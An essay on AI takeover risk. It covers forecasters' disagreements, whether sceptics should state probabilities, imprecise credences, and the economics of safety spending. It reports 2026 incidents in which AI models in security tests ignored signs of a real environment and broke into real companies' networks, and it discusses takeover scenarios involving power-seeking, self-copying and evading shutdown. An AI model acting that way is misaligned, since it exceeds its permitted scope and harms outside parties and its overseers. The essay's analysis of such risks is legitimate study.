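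The five alignment researchers are Christiano, Soares, Nanda, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah. Soares was still lecturing on the threat of extinction in March 2026, and Christiano was publicly describing a high risk of takeover that November. If neither of them halves his estimate by 2030, the other three would all have to halve theirs. The groups expected this outcome to widen their disagreement.

AI systems broke into real companies' networks during security tests in 2026, which doesn't settle the question about developers disabling an AI. The question lists hacking as an example of power-seeking, but a model that hacks because testers told it to is a doubtful case, and the developer must also try to disable or destroy the system. If the question resolves as yes, the result will favour the concerned group by a factor of six, because that group gave it a 30% chance and the sceptics gave it 5%.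 An onlooker who had given the concerned group's general picture of AI a 10% chance of being right, and the sceptics' 90%, should then give the concerned group's picture 40%. The break-ins don't settle the METR question either, since getting into a network is different from surviving there and evading shutdown.

### A disagreement about when, and about how the world works

The two groups disagreed much less about the distant future. The sceptics gave a median probability of 90%, and the concerned group 88%, that AI will outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100. The organisers also asked about bad outcomes from AI: extinction, the loss of half the population, or average human well-being below 4 out of 10.

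| When one of these outcomes occurs | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| At any time before 3023 | 30% | 40% |

These are medians too, so the columns don't add up exactly. The disasters include ones that people cause by misusing AI, and nobody has a track record of forecasting a thousand years ahead. Still, someone who puts the chance of eventual disaster at 30% and the chance of catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12% doesn't find the general idea of AI disaster absurd.

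In the question closest to takeover, participants forecast when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future, with as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450, although three sceptics said never. Some participants thought this could be a good outcome, and it would count as a takeover only if it went against human wishes. The sceptics expected a long delay because people might still be needed for a "long tail" of important tasks, robots would lag behind software, and societies might decide not to deploy powerful AI widely. Such sceptics already believe that powerful AI is possible, so an advocate would do better to ask them why they expect displacement to take so long.

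Rosenberg and colleagues think the two sides disagree about more than AI. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The concerned group started from the many species that died out after a more intelligent one arrived, and thought past rates of change were a poor guide to something so new. Both accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim was that AI would wipe out a species that has lasted hundreds of thousands of years, or that people would go on living safely beside something much cleverer than themselves.

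Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary disagreed about how to interpret this. One asked whether the concerned group trusts long theoretical arguments on every subject or only on this one, which might be special pleading. Another replied that anybody who predicts a break with history has to rely on theory, because the historical evidence is against them. The first reader accepted this but said that long arguments about the future are usually wrong even when there is a good reason for making them, and that this one had failed to persuade able people with good forecasting records. That is a fair point against a credence of 90%, but a weaker one against 5%, which already leaves a 95% chance of no catastrophe.

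The same pattern appears in public arguments. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to analyse what guests on Lex Fridman's podcast said about AI between 2018 and early 2026. The models broke each argument into premises and labelled each premise as a current fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or a value judgement. They then compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk to find the premises at the root of each disagreement.

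Of these roots, 40% were claims about causes, 26% were forecasts, 19% were facts and 11% were values. Facts made up a larger share of the premises, at 39%. One pair was LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control superintelligence permanently. They agree about what AI can do today and that extinction would be unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safeguards to keep up and whether a world full of well-behaved AI systems could recover from a failure.

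Koçak and colleagues studied the guests of only one podcast. About three-quarters of the conclusions rested partly on premises that the speaker never stated and the language models had to infer. Speakers were especially likely to leave value judgements unstated, so the models may have missed some conflicts over values. But if the general finding is right, advocates and sceptics can agree on every detail of an incident report and still give it different likelihood ratios, because they disagree about what causes such incidents.

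### An hour at Harvard

Newcomers change their minds more easily. On 11 March 2026 Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard on the case that advanced AI could cause extinction. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising common objections, before the audience asked its own questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, which Soares and Kestin wrote, compares the answers 89 audience members gave before and after the event.

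Respondents chose from seven ranges of probability for extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, assuming that AI companies went largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, and the mean from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people didn't change their answer, but 29 raised it and only six lowered it. Of the 15 who had previously heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them.

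An argument can be new evidence to someone who hasn't heard it, so it makes sense that the newcomers moved most. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration had already heard the main arguments in the tournament. But the people at Harvard had chosen to attend, and some may have given a higher answer afterwards out of politeness, even in an anonymous poll.

For anyone who wasn't there, the shift gives almost no evidence about AI. A good speaker would probably win over part of a friendly audience whether the argument was sound or flawed, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. The result should also make people wary of their own reactions. Someone who expects a talk to leave her more worried should either be more worried before she goes or discount how she feels afterwards.

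### How surprising was 2026?

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had ignored signs that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, though it found no attempt to hide what they had done. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems.

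A sceptic can call this an ordinary accident, since engineers misconfigure things and a program designed to attack computers will attack whatever it can reach. She might say that such incidents had an 80% chance of happening by now if a takeover is coming this century and a 60% chance if it isn't. That ratio of 1.3 raises her probability of takeover from 0.1% to 0.13%. An advocate might answer that he has warned for years about systems that pursue a task regardless of the consequences, and that the models' disregard for the warning signs matters more than the faulty connection. If he puts the two chances at 80% and 20%, the ratio is 4 and his probability rises from 20% to 50%.

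These numbers are only illustrative, but they show that the two have to argue about how often AI systems would behave like this in a world where people stay in control. The sceptic should be careful with her 60%, because events seem less surprising once they have happened, and in 2023 the median sceptic gave only a 5% chance to a related event, the disabling of a power-seeking AI. The advocate should also be careful, because the models concealed nothing, which is slightly more likely if AI systems aren't disposed to scheme against people. The incidents at several companies also count for less than the same number of unrelated ones, because the companies train and test their models in similar ways.

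In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. The concerned group had predicted this kind of feedback in 2023. How much the estimate should move a sceptic depends on why she doubts a takeover. If she thought AI progress would soon stall, it is strong evidence against her view. If she already expected powerful AI by 2100 but thought it would take centuries more to displace people, faster research shortens part of the delay but is weak evidence about robots, regulation or the goals AI systems will have. She might reasonably judge the finding twice as likely if a takeover is coming as if it is not.

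A sceptic who started 2026 at 0.1% would reach only 0.8% even if she accepted the advocate's likelihood ratio of 4 for the break-ins and multiplied it by 2 for the research. The same update would take somebody at 1% to about 7%, and an advocate at 20% to 67%. These figures are somewhat too high, because more capable models make both break-ins and faster research more likely, so the two are not independent evidence. The sceptic can therefore take the events of 2026 seriously and still be well below 5%.

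People can also disagree about whether a piece of evidence should raise or lower the estimated risk. In the adversarial collaboration, the organisers asked how the risk of catastrophe would change if the world economy grew by more than 15% in a single year before 2070. Ten of the 22 participants thought it would rise, eight thought it would fall, and four thought it would stay the same. Such growth would show that AI had become extremely powerful, but also that people had managed to put it to use. A public accident is similarly ambiguous if it persuades companies to be more careful.

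Other people's alarm is also evidence. Green (2026), in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*, announced that 42 mathematicians had written to the society's president to say that the speed of AI development worried them. He stressed that mathematicians can see this speed for themselves, without relying on the companies. Terence Tao published the announcement on his blog and supported the letter, but he was not eligible to sign it because he had worked with the AI industry. The letter is good evidence against the view that AI progress is mostly hype, but much weaker evidence of takeover, because watching AI prove theorems doesn't show whether it would seize power.

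The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made a similar distinction about Coxon, whose resignation had started the autumn's debate. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, told readers not to worry about extinction by 2030, although he thinks AI is already doing harm. He welcomed Coxon's account as a sign of what people inside OpenAI and Anthropic believe, but thought some of Coxon's other claims were speculative or outside his expertise. This is a reasonable way to treat Coxon's testimony, because with thousands of people working at these companies, at least one frightened resignation was likely whether or not the danger is real.

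### How Gowers came to reconsider

The mathematician Timothy Gowers has described changing his mind in more detail than most sceptics have. In January 2025 he recorded a three-hour conversation with Yudkowsky, which never appeared. His main argument then was that an AI would have to want things before it could want to kill everyone, and that it wasn't clear that AI has wants. Gowers now classes this among "layer-1 arguments", the objections that occur to people when they first consider a subject and that specialists answered long ago. Further layers contain replies to those answers, and so on. He says that a person who dismisses the risk needs to have a response to the specialists, though he doesn't say that the specialists are right.

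A change like this can raise a credence without any new evidence of danger. Someone who would otherwise give extinction by AI a 1% chance might settle on 0.1% because he thinks the argument about wants makes it ten times less likely. If he then learns that the argument has a good answer and drops it completely, he returns to 1%. To go higher, he needs a positive reason to expect extinction.

Gowers also admits he had avoided the subject. Climate change was his "anxiety of choice", and he was afraid that if he came to believe the risk from AI was high, he would have to do something about it. He compares this to not reading Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* because people had told him it would turn him vegetarian. Anyone who avoids the other side's best arguments for such a reason will stay confident, but the fact that he hasn't seen a good argument is then no evidence that none exist.

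After he agreed to advise the new safety institute, he read Soares and Yudkowsky's book within 24 hours and found it better than the reviews had led him to expect. He also studied an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and found parts of it disturbing. He had previously been too lazy to look at it properly. He had to throw away a half-written post and start again.

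His account is a poor guide to how often sceptics change their minds, because those who look again and keep their doubts seldom write about it. He also hasn't become a typical advocate. He hopes to nudge readers towards taking the problem seriously, but says he is far too uncertain to persuade anyone of a particular position.

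## May a sceptic decline to give a number?

Gowers has explained at length why he reconsidered AI risk, but he still hasn't put a probability on it. He may simply be undecided. Other people refuse on principle, and they can mean three different things by it:

- A probability is meaningless for an event that can happen only once.
- Such a probability has a meaning, but nobody has the evidence to support one for AI takeover.
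- People may use a number for their own decisions, but governments shouldn't base policy on it.

Narayanan and Kapoor think that nobody has justified a figure for existential risk from AI, and that governments shouldn't act on such figures. They don't object in principle to assigning probabilities to unique events. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they say they largely agree with Scott Alexander's defence of the practice.

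People who think such probabilities are meaningless are harder to find. Ben Chugg and Vaden Masrani come fairly close to that view in a 2024 podcast episode attacking Alexander's defence, *Contra Scott Alexander on Probability*. But even they say they aren't defending frequentism, the view that a probability is how often something happens over many trials.

### Does a one-off event have a probability?

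Alexander's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* starts from ordinary speech. Nobody objects when an expert says that people are very unlikely to reach Mars by 2050. But they are also very unlikely to reach Pluto or the Andromeda galaxy by then, and the three are not equally unlikely. The expert could invent more phrases to tell them apart, or she could use percentages, which everyone already knows how to compare.

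Alexander also argues that good forecasters' numbers are useful. If the Samotsvety group gives a 17% chance that a president will be impeached, it will raise that number when impeachment becomes more likely, and an oil trader who relies on it will do better than one who picks numbers at random. If someone still insists that it isn't a real probability, Alexander offers to call it a "shmrobability" and keep using it the same way.

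This is a good answer to the claim that the numbers are meaningless, but a weaker one to Narayanan and Kapoor. Samotsvety's 17% is useful because the group has a track record on similar questions, and nobody has such a record on takeover.

Chugg and Masrani object most strongly to the idea that 50% can describe both a fair coin and total ignorance. Alexander replies that a probability describes the balance between outcomes, not how much a person knows. He is right about a single bet, since a bet on heads is worth the same whether the coin is known to be fair or its bias is completely unknown. But if each coin then lands heads ten times in a row, the probability of heads on the next toss should stay at 50% for the fair coin, while Laplace's rule gives 11/12, or about 92%, for the other. The original 50% didn't show this difference, which is a reason to say more than the number, but not to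 withhold it.

Someone who refuses to state a probability still relies on one when making choices. *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga 2010) describes a bet that loses $10 if some claim is true and wins $15 if it is false. If the claim is that it will rain tomorrow, someone who cares only about the money should take the bet if she thinks the chance of rain is below 60% and refuse it if she thinks it is higher. Her choice shows which side of 60% she is on, even if she says that weather forecasts are nonsense. Similarly, a sceptic who opposes a safety law because the danger is too remote to justify the cost has judged the probability of that danger to be below some level.

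In *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology*, Masrani proposes that people choose without probabilities by suggesting possible actions, criticising them, and taking the one that best survives the criticism. But one obvious criticism of an expensive precaution is that the danger it guards against won't happen, and people can't judge that criticism without some idea of how likely the danger is.

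But a choice shows only whether a probability is above or below a threshold. The person who takes the rain bet might think rain is 5% likely or 55% likely. A sceptic can therefore decline to choose between 0.2% and 2% for takeover and still be committed to a probability below 20%.

### Unknown does not mean safe

Some people refuse to give a number and then behave as if they had said zero. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander calls this the "safe uncertainty fallacy", the argument that AI will be fine because nobody has any idea what will happen. He was criticising Tyler Cowen, who had concluded that society should go ahead with AI because new technology is unpredictable.

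Cowen also argued that destruction is easier to describe than a future in which everything still works. People who argue for long enough about the future as if it were a blank slate will therefore talk themselves into pessimism, he thought. That may well happen, and it is a reason to lower an estimate that came out of years of such arguments, but it doesn't show by how much. Cowen called the danger a "distant possibility", and Alexander complained that this could mean 1% or 33%.

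Past cases don't help much, because each side can choose the ones that support its view. None of the hundred or so major inventions since the start of farming has killed everyone, which suggests a risk near zero. But by Alexander's count, a more intelligent human species has replaced its predecessor about a dozen times, and the predecessor died out each time, which suggests a risk near 100%. He reports that people on the forum LessWrong call this "reference class tennis".

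His own rule is that a person who is totally uncertain about a claim should give it a 50% probability, as she would for the nonsense question "are bloxors greeblic?" He is right that anyone who gives a different figure is relying on some knowledge and should say what it is, but the 50% is doubtful.

Suppose we know only that a car took between one and two hours to travel 60 miles. If every journey time is equally likely, there is a 50% chance that it took less than 90 minutes. If instead every average speed between 30 and 60 miles an hour is equally likely, the chance of the same event is 67%. Chandler's *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* sets out a general version of this puzzle as a difficulty for anyone who represents complete ignorance by a single probability function. Ignorance about AI therefore doesn't justify assigning takeover a probability of zero, 5% or 50%.

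### When a government uses the number

Narayanan and Kapoor make a separate argument about the legitimacy of public policy. Someone who offers odds on a horse race doesn't owe anyone a reason, since people can ignore him, but a government should be able to explain why it restricts people, since they can't ignore a law. They take it as a core principle of liberal democracy that the state shouldn't limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

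Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a law restricting the release of open AI models, which people can download and run themselves. A company that would lose business under such a law could ask what justifies it. "The median expert says 3%" is a poor answer if nobody can explain where the 3% came from. Narayanan and Kapoor do not object to companies using such forecasts privately. They would also accept a less thorough justification for milder policies, such as preparing for economic disruption.

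Governments sometimes apply a similar standard to the use of force. *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2017) describes a case from 2007, when American intelligence found that Syria was building a nuclear reactor. The CIA's director, Michael Hayden, told President George W. Bush that the reactor was of course part of a weapons programme, but he could report this only with low confidence because analysts couldn't find the rest of the programme. Bush's policy allowed a pre-emptive strike only against an imminent threat, and he decided not to attack.

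The state can impose on people who reasonably object by allowing AI development as well as by restricting it. Someone who thinks AI development has a 10% chance of ending human self-government could ask the state to justify exposing her to that risk. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that whoever wants to restrict freedom must justify doing so, which is a respectable view about what governments owe their citizens.

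They also do more than say the risk is uncertain. They want policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and they argue that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. One of their readers asked whether the same uncertainty shouldn't apply to their own position. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident about what raises it, and policies should also do some good if the risk turns out to be high.

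The argument from legitimacy is strongest against a law whose only support is the median of a survey. It is much weaker when officials can point to evidence that others can examine, such as the 2026 incidents in which AI systems broke into real companies' networks. Officials could defend a law on testing by describing those incidents, without quoting anyone's p(doom).

### Is p(doom) a good way to start a conversation?

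The economist Tim Harford (2026) makes a more practical complaint in *The problem with P(doom)*, which is that people make predictions for many reasons besides wanting to know the future. Some predictions are small talk, and others are meant to attract attention or build a reputation. Roger Babson, an early economic forecaster, tried to apply Newton's physics to the economy. The method didn't work especially well, but he succeeded by advertising the forecasts that came true.

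Even an accurate forecast can leave out what matters. Harford retells a story about planners at a large maker of mainframe computers who had carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but hadn't thought seriously about what kind of machine would supply it. They could have got the figure exactly right and still been unprepared for laptops and games consoles. Harford wants serious conversations about regulating AI, including how to stop it from killing everyone, and he doubts that "the ritual exchange of P(doom) estimates" is a good way to begin them.

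Some advocates agree with him. *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* reports Yudkowsky's objection that people with the same number may have wildly different pictures of what will happen, and that the figure has become "some sort of weird astrological sign". He would rather ask what policy would be enough to prevent extinction. One reader of the post supported this by recalling an argument about free speech. It went nowhere until he described the rules he wanted for social media, and then he and his opponent quickly agreed.

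Another reader thought it would be crazy to discuss the risk of takeover without giving an overall estimate. Alexander also answers people who say that numbers replace reasoning. He compares quoting the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio's 20% estimate for a global catastrophe to saying that climate scientists believe in global warming. The listener learns that an informed person has arguments she can look up, even though the figure isn't itself an argument.

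Harford is probably right that a discussion shouldn't open with numbers. Two people who start with 0.1% and 20% tend to defend their numbers, and two who both start with 10% may wrongly think they agree. But two people who never exchange numbers can talk for an hour about "serious risks" without noticing that one thinks takeover is two hundred times as likely as the other does.

### A range instead of a number

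A sceptic who finds any single figure arbitrary can give an imprecise credence, which is a range or a set of probabilities. For takeover she might say 0.1% to 10%. Elga opposes such ranges but gives a good example of why people want them. A stranger in the street pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. Nobody has statistics about such bags, so it seems silly to say that the chance of toothpaste coming next is exactly 54%. It seems more honest to give a range such as 10% to 80%. John Maynard Keynes felt the same about copper prices twenty years ahead, for which he saw "no scientific basis on which to form any calculable probability whatever".

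A range can be enough to make a decision. Suppose a merchant is shipping goods worth £100,000 and can say only that the ship has between a 0.1% and a 10% chance of sinking. Her average loss without insurance is between £100 and £10,000. If she cares only about averages, she should buy insurance at £50 and refuse it at £20,000, wherever the true risk lies in her range. At £2,000 the range is not enough, because insurance is a bad deal if the risk is 0.1% and a good one if it is 10%.

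Similarly, a sceptic whose range is 0.1% to 10% can reject a measure that would be worthwhile only if takeover were more than 20% likely, and accept one that would be worthwhile even at 0.01%. If the threshold is 2%, which falls inside her range, she has to think harder or adopt a further rule, such as one of those Chandler lists. Maximin, a cautious rule, picks the option whose worst average result is best, so the merchant would pay £2,000 to avoid a possible average loss of £10,000. A more permissive rule allows any choice that is best for at least one probability in the range, so the merchant could buy or not.

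The range must not be too wide. If a sceptic starts with a range of 0.1% to 10% and sees evidence that is twice as likely if a takeover is coming as if one isn't, her range becomes about 0.2% to 18%. But if she starts with 0% to 100%, no evidence can move either end, and the range leaves almost every decision unsettled.

### Elga's two bets

Elga thinks that even a moderate range leads to foolish choices. He adds a second bet to the one about rain, and tells the person in advance that she will be offered both:

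- Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't.
- Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't.

Taking both bets guarantees a gain of $5, so it makes no sense to refuse both. Someone with a single credence in rain will never refuse both, because Bet A is attractive below 60% and Bet B above 40%. But someone whose credence ranges from 10% to 80% could refuse Bet A because rain might be 80% likely, and then refuse Bet B because rain might be only 10% likely. The permissive rule allows both refusals, so she can lose out on a certain $5.

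Elga considers several ways to defend using a range. The sceptic could always bet according to the middle of her range, but then she would bet exactly like someone whose probability is 45%, so she might as well give that number. She could narrow her range to fit each choice she makes, but then putting on a raincoat would make her more confident of rain. Or she could resolve to take Bet B if she has refused Bet A, but Elga replies that if she cares only about money, the earlier refusal makes no difference to what Bet B is now worth to her.

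Chandler answers that Elga hasn't shown that every rule for imprecise credences has this problem. Elga's reasoning treats each bet as if it were the only one, although the person knows both are coming. Under the cautious rule, if she has already taken Bet A, she will take Bet B, because that guarantees $5, while refusing it leaves her with an average result that could be as bad as losing $5. If she has refused Bet A, she will refuse Bet B too and get nothing. She can foresee that taking Bet A leads to $5 and refusing it leads to nothing, so she takes both bets.

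The most permissive rules still allow her to refuse both bets, as Chandler accepts. Bradley and Steele (2014) also defend imprecise credences in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* and argue that Elga's assumptions about rational choice are too strong.

Elga's example does suggest that a sceptic who gives a range can be tempted to use whichever end suits her, such as 0.1% when a politician proposes a safety law and 10% when she applies for a grant to study AI risk. She can avoid this by considering her decisions together, as the person with the two bets should.

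### Separating evidence from ignorance

A range of probabilities doesn't show why it is wide. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology proposes several tools for showing the reason. His main example is a six-sided die of which someone has seen only three sides. One has a star, two are blank, and the unseen three could have anything on them. The roll is random, but the person also doesn't know what is on half of the die, and Lohn thinks this kind of ignorance is the larger part of the uncertainty about AI.

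| Measure | How to work it out | Value for a star |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | share of all the sides known to have a star | 1/6, or 17% |
| Plausibility | share of all the sides that could have a star | 4/6, or 67% |
| Probability | share of the visible sides that have a star | 1/3, or 33% |

Belief, in this technical sense, is the strength of the evidence for a claim. Plausibility is one minus the strength of the evidence against it. The gap between them is due to ignorance, and if someone had seen all six sides, the three measures would be equal.

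In Lohn's next example, Mrs Peacock, a witness who is 80% reliable, accuses Colonel Mustard of murder. Her testimony supports an 80% Belief that he is guilty, but not a 20% Belief that he is innocent, because if she is unreliable, her testimony is no evidence either way. If a second witness, who is 75% reliable, accuses Professor Plum instead, the two witnesses can't both be reliable. There is a 20% chance (0.80 × 0.25) that Mrs Peacock is reliable and the second witness isn't.

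Lohn suggests that experts on AI report three numbers that add up to 100%: their certainty that a catastrophe will happen, their certainty that it won't, and their ignorance. For the die these are 17%, 33% and 50%. He works out a probability by dividing the first number by the sum of the first two. Very different states of mind can then lie behind the 25% that the concerned group gave in the adversarial collaboration:

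| Certain of catastrophe | Certain of no catastrophe | Ignorance | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 75% | 0% | 25% | 25% |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 99.6% | 99.7% | 25% |

The sceptics' 0.1% and the concerned group's 25% could even be consistent with the same Belief in catastrophe. If both groups put it at 0.05%, the sceptics could be 49.95% certain that nothing will happen and the concerned group only 0.15%. They would then agree about the evidence for danger but disagree about the evidence for safety and about how much they know. Lohn doesn't think this is what happened, since the two groups clearly found different arguments convincing, but nobody asked them the questions that would settle it.

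Lohn's last tools combine the views of several experts. Suppose one expert is 15% certain of catastrophe and another, working independently, is 20% certain. If both are undecided about the remainder, the combined Belief is 32% and the Plausibility is 100%. If both assign the remainder to safety, their views partly conflict. Dempster's rule discards the conflicting part and rescales what is left, so Belief and Plausibility are both 4.2%. Yager's rule treats the conflict as ignorance, so Belief is 3% and Plausibility is 32%. For experts who have read the same evidence, Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling, which works more like an average.

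The same 15% and 20% can therefore produce a Belief of 3% or 32%. Lohn admits that having several rules, with varied and sometimes strange results, is an important shortcoming. He also accepts that people may be less accurate with these measures than with probabilities, which they have practised more. His formula for probability also gives poor results when ignorance is high. For example, someone who had seen only one side of the die, and found a star on it, would get a probability of 100% for a star.

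People may also misquote the results. "Experts find AI catastrophe 99.7% plausible" would be an alarming headline, but the figure could mean only that the experts know almost nothing. The simplest part of the proposal avoids these problems. Lohn wants policymakers to keep asking for a probability, but also to ask how strong the evidence is that the event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't, which experts can answer in words.

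### A number and the confidence behind it

Friedman and Zeckhauser still use a probability, but they separately describe a person's confidence in it, meaning how good a basis the person has for it. They divide this confidence into three parts.

The reliability of evidence is how far a judgement depends on facts about the case rather than prior assumptions. An analyst can give a candidate a 50% chance of winning because careful polling shows a tie, or because the analyst hasn't studied the election.

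The range of reasonable opinion is how far well-informed people could differ. When American officials were deciding whether Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Pakistan, the head of the CIA team searching for him put the probability at 95%, and the agency's deputy director, Michael Morell, put it at 60%. President Obama asked why their estimates differed, and Morell explained that the agency's mistakes about Iraqi weapons had made him wary of circumstantial evidence. This explanation was more useful to Obama than an average of the two numbers.

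Responsiveness to new information is how much an estimate is likely to change if people keep investigating. In autumn 2010 Obama asked for more intelligence about the compound. By the following spring the evidence was still inconclusive, but analysts had run out of good ways to get more and the risk that the occupants would leave was growing, so he ordered the raid.

People seem able to use these distinctions. Friedman and Zeckhauser gave 223 national security professionals imaginary decisions, such as whether to raid a compound that had a 60% or 75% chance of holding hostages. They varied how reliable the evidence was, how much the analysts disagreed and whether further work could change the estimate. All three affected how the professionals judged the decision.

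Narayanan and Kapoor think estimates of existential risk from AI rest on weak evidence and vary too widely. They are right that the estimates vary widely, from far below 1% to above 90%. People differ in how much new information would change their estimates. The median sceptic in the adversarial collaboration expected that resolving most of the cruxes would change their estimate only a little.

A sceptic could say all of this briefly: "I think there is about a 1% chance that AI systems will have taken lasting control of humanity's future by the end of 2036. I have low confidence in that figure because it rests mostly on my general view of how slowly the world changes, and because well-informed people give very different figures. I would raise it to about 3% if independent testers found that AI could copy itself and evade shutdown."

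The advocate can now ask, for example, why the sceptic expects the world to change slowly and why the test result would only triple her estimate. If she thinks even "about 1%" is too precise, she can say "less than 5%", which still answers his original question of whether she could be more than 95% sure.

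## What does conceding five percent commit a sceptic to?

When a sceptic says "about 5%", the advocate usually replies that a 5% chance of eight billion deaths is 400 million expected deaths, more than six times the number who died in the Second World War. Nobody would dismiss a war on that scale, he argues, so she must now support strong action against AI, perhaps even a worldwide halt to its development.

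This is an expected-value argument. The expected value of a choice is the average of its possible results, weighted by how likely each one is. The advocate's sum treats losing control as if it were as bad as everyone dying, though a takeover might leave people alive. A sceptic who thinks losing control is half as bad can halve the expected loss, which would still be enormous.

The multiplication is correct, but 400 million measures only the danger. To win support for a policy, the advocate still has to show how much it would reduce that danger and what it would cost.

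### How much would the policy change?

A 5% chance that a village will flood next winter is no reason for the council to build a wall on the wrong side of the river, however many people live in the village.

For a policy on AI, the expected number of lives saved is

risk of takeover × share of that risk the policy removes × 8 billion.

| Risk of takeover | Policy removes 1% of the risk | Policy removes a tenth | Policy removes all of it |
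|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4 million | 40 million | 400 million |
| 0.1% | 80,000 | 800,000 | 8 million |

The sceptic's credence matters a great deal, since the same proportional cut in risk saves fifty times as many expected lives at 5% as at 0.1%. But the effectiveness of the intervention matters just as much. An advocate who puts the risk at 5% might campaign for a treaty that removes one five-hundredth of it, while a sceptic who puts it at 0.1% funds research that removes a tenth. By their own estimates, both lower the probability of takeover by 0.01 percentage points, and so do equal good.

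A policy can also backfire. If there is a 60% chance that a law would cut the risk by a tenth and a 40% chance that it would raise it by a tenth, the expected cut is only a fiftieth. At a 5% risk of takeover, the law then saves 8 million expected lives, instead of the 40 million it would save if it were certain to cut the risk by a tenth. If the two chances were equal, it would save no lives in expectation.

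One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay thought this problem made probabilities useless for AI policy. Astronomers can estimate the risk from an asteroid assuming nobody tries to deflect it, then work out how much a deflection mission would help. AI has no such baseline, because companies try to make their systems controllable as a normal part of building a product. The reader is right that p(doom) alone doesn't show the effect of a policy. But to judge a proposed law, a government needs only the difference between two estimates of the risk, one with the law and one without it, and neither requires imagining a world without any safety work.

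### What a small risk is worth paying to reduce

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Charles Jones (2025) accounts for how effectively spending reduces the risk. American agencies value preventing one death at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth about $100,000 to each person, which is more than US annual GDP per person. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP to limit a disease with a death rate of about 0.3%.

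In his main case, Jones then assumes that AI poses a one-time risk of extinction ten years from now. He also assumes that spending could remove at most half of this risk, and that spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. If the risk is 1%, optimal spending in the model is 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, without counting future generations. If the risk is 0.1%, optimal spending is zero.

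Putting other values into his formula shows how a person's credence and her view of effectiveness combine. The last column gives the point below which even the first dollar isn't worth spending.

| Risk of extinction | Best yearly spending in the main case | Spend nothing if a year's GDP would remove less than this share of the removable risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | none | 81% |
| 1% | 15.8% of GDP | 15% |
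| 5% | about 33% of GDP | 3% |

The advocate's best argument from the concession is that a sceptic who grants 5% and opposes all spending has to believe that spending a year of America's entire output would barely reduce the risk. She might believe that, since nobody has measured how well safety spending works, and Jones chose his main figure for illustration. When he ran the model ten million times with varied assumptions, including risks from 0% to 2%, optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP but was zero in a third of the runs. He also assumes that spending never makes things worse, and he doesn't assess a ban.

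Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, use probabilities of 1%, which they consider consistent with LeCun's low estimates, and find that society should still give up at least 10% of its consumption every year to avoid the risk. But they compare a risky world with one in which the danger has gone completely, so the 10% is the price of perfect safety, which no available policy offers. The 1% is also high for LeCun, whom the Wikipedia table puts below 0.01%.

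In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley base their argument on how much the risk can be reduced rather than how large it is. They propose American measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters that would cost less than $400 billion over a decade. They judge that these measures would lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points, which would save about 181,500 American lives on average. The reduction is worth at least $646 billion when each life is valued at a cautious $7 million and the total is heavily discounted because the benefit comes later.

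The proposed AI measures, mostly research on safety and governance, might cost up to $10 billion of the total. By the same cautious method, that spending is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% would have to think the measures remove about 1.5% of it to justify the spending, while someone who puts the risk at 5% would have to think they remove only about 0.03%.

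On Jones's main assumptions, spending $10 billion would remove only about 0.01% of the risk. He assumes that the first dollars are not much more effective than later ones, but a sceptic might think that a field with little money could achieve a lot with its first few billion. She could then support a modest research programme even if she puts the risk at 0.1%, where optimal spending in Jones's model is zero.

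### What caution could cost

Research mostly costs money, but slowing AI down also delays any benefits it would bring. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who helped find the gap in the Brookhaven safety argument, thinks this delay could be very harmful. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he rejects the comparison with Russian roulette and instead compares the choice to a patient's decision about risky heart surgery. Disease, ageing and other causes kill 170,000 people a day, and he thinks superintelligence might prevent most of those deaths.

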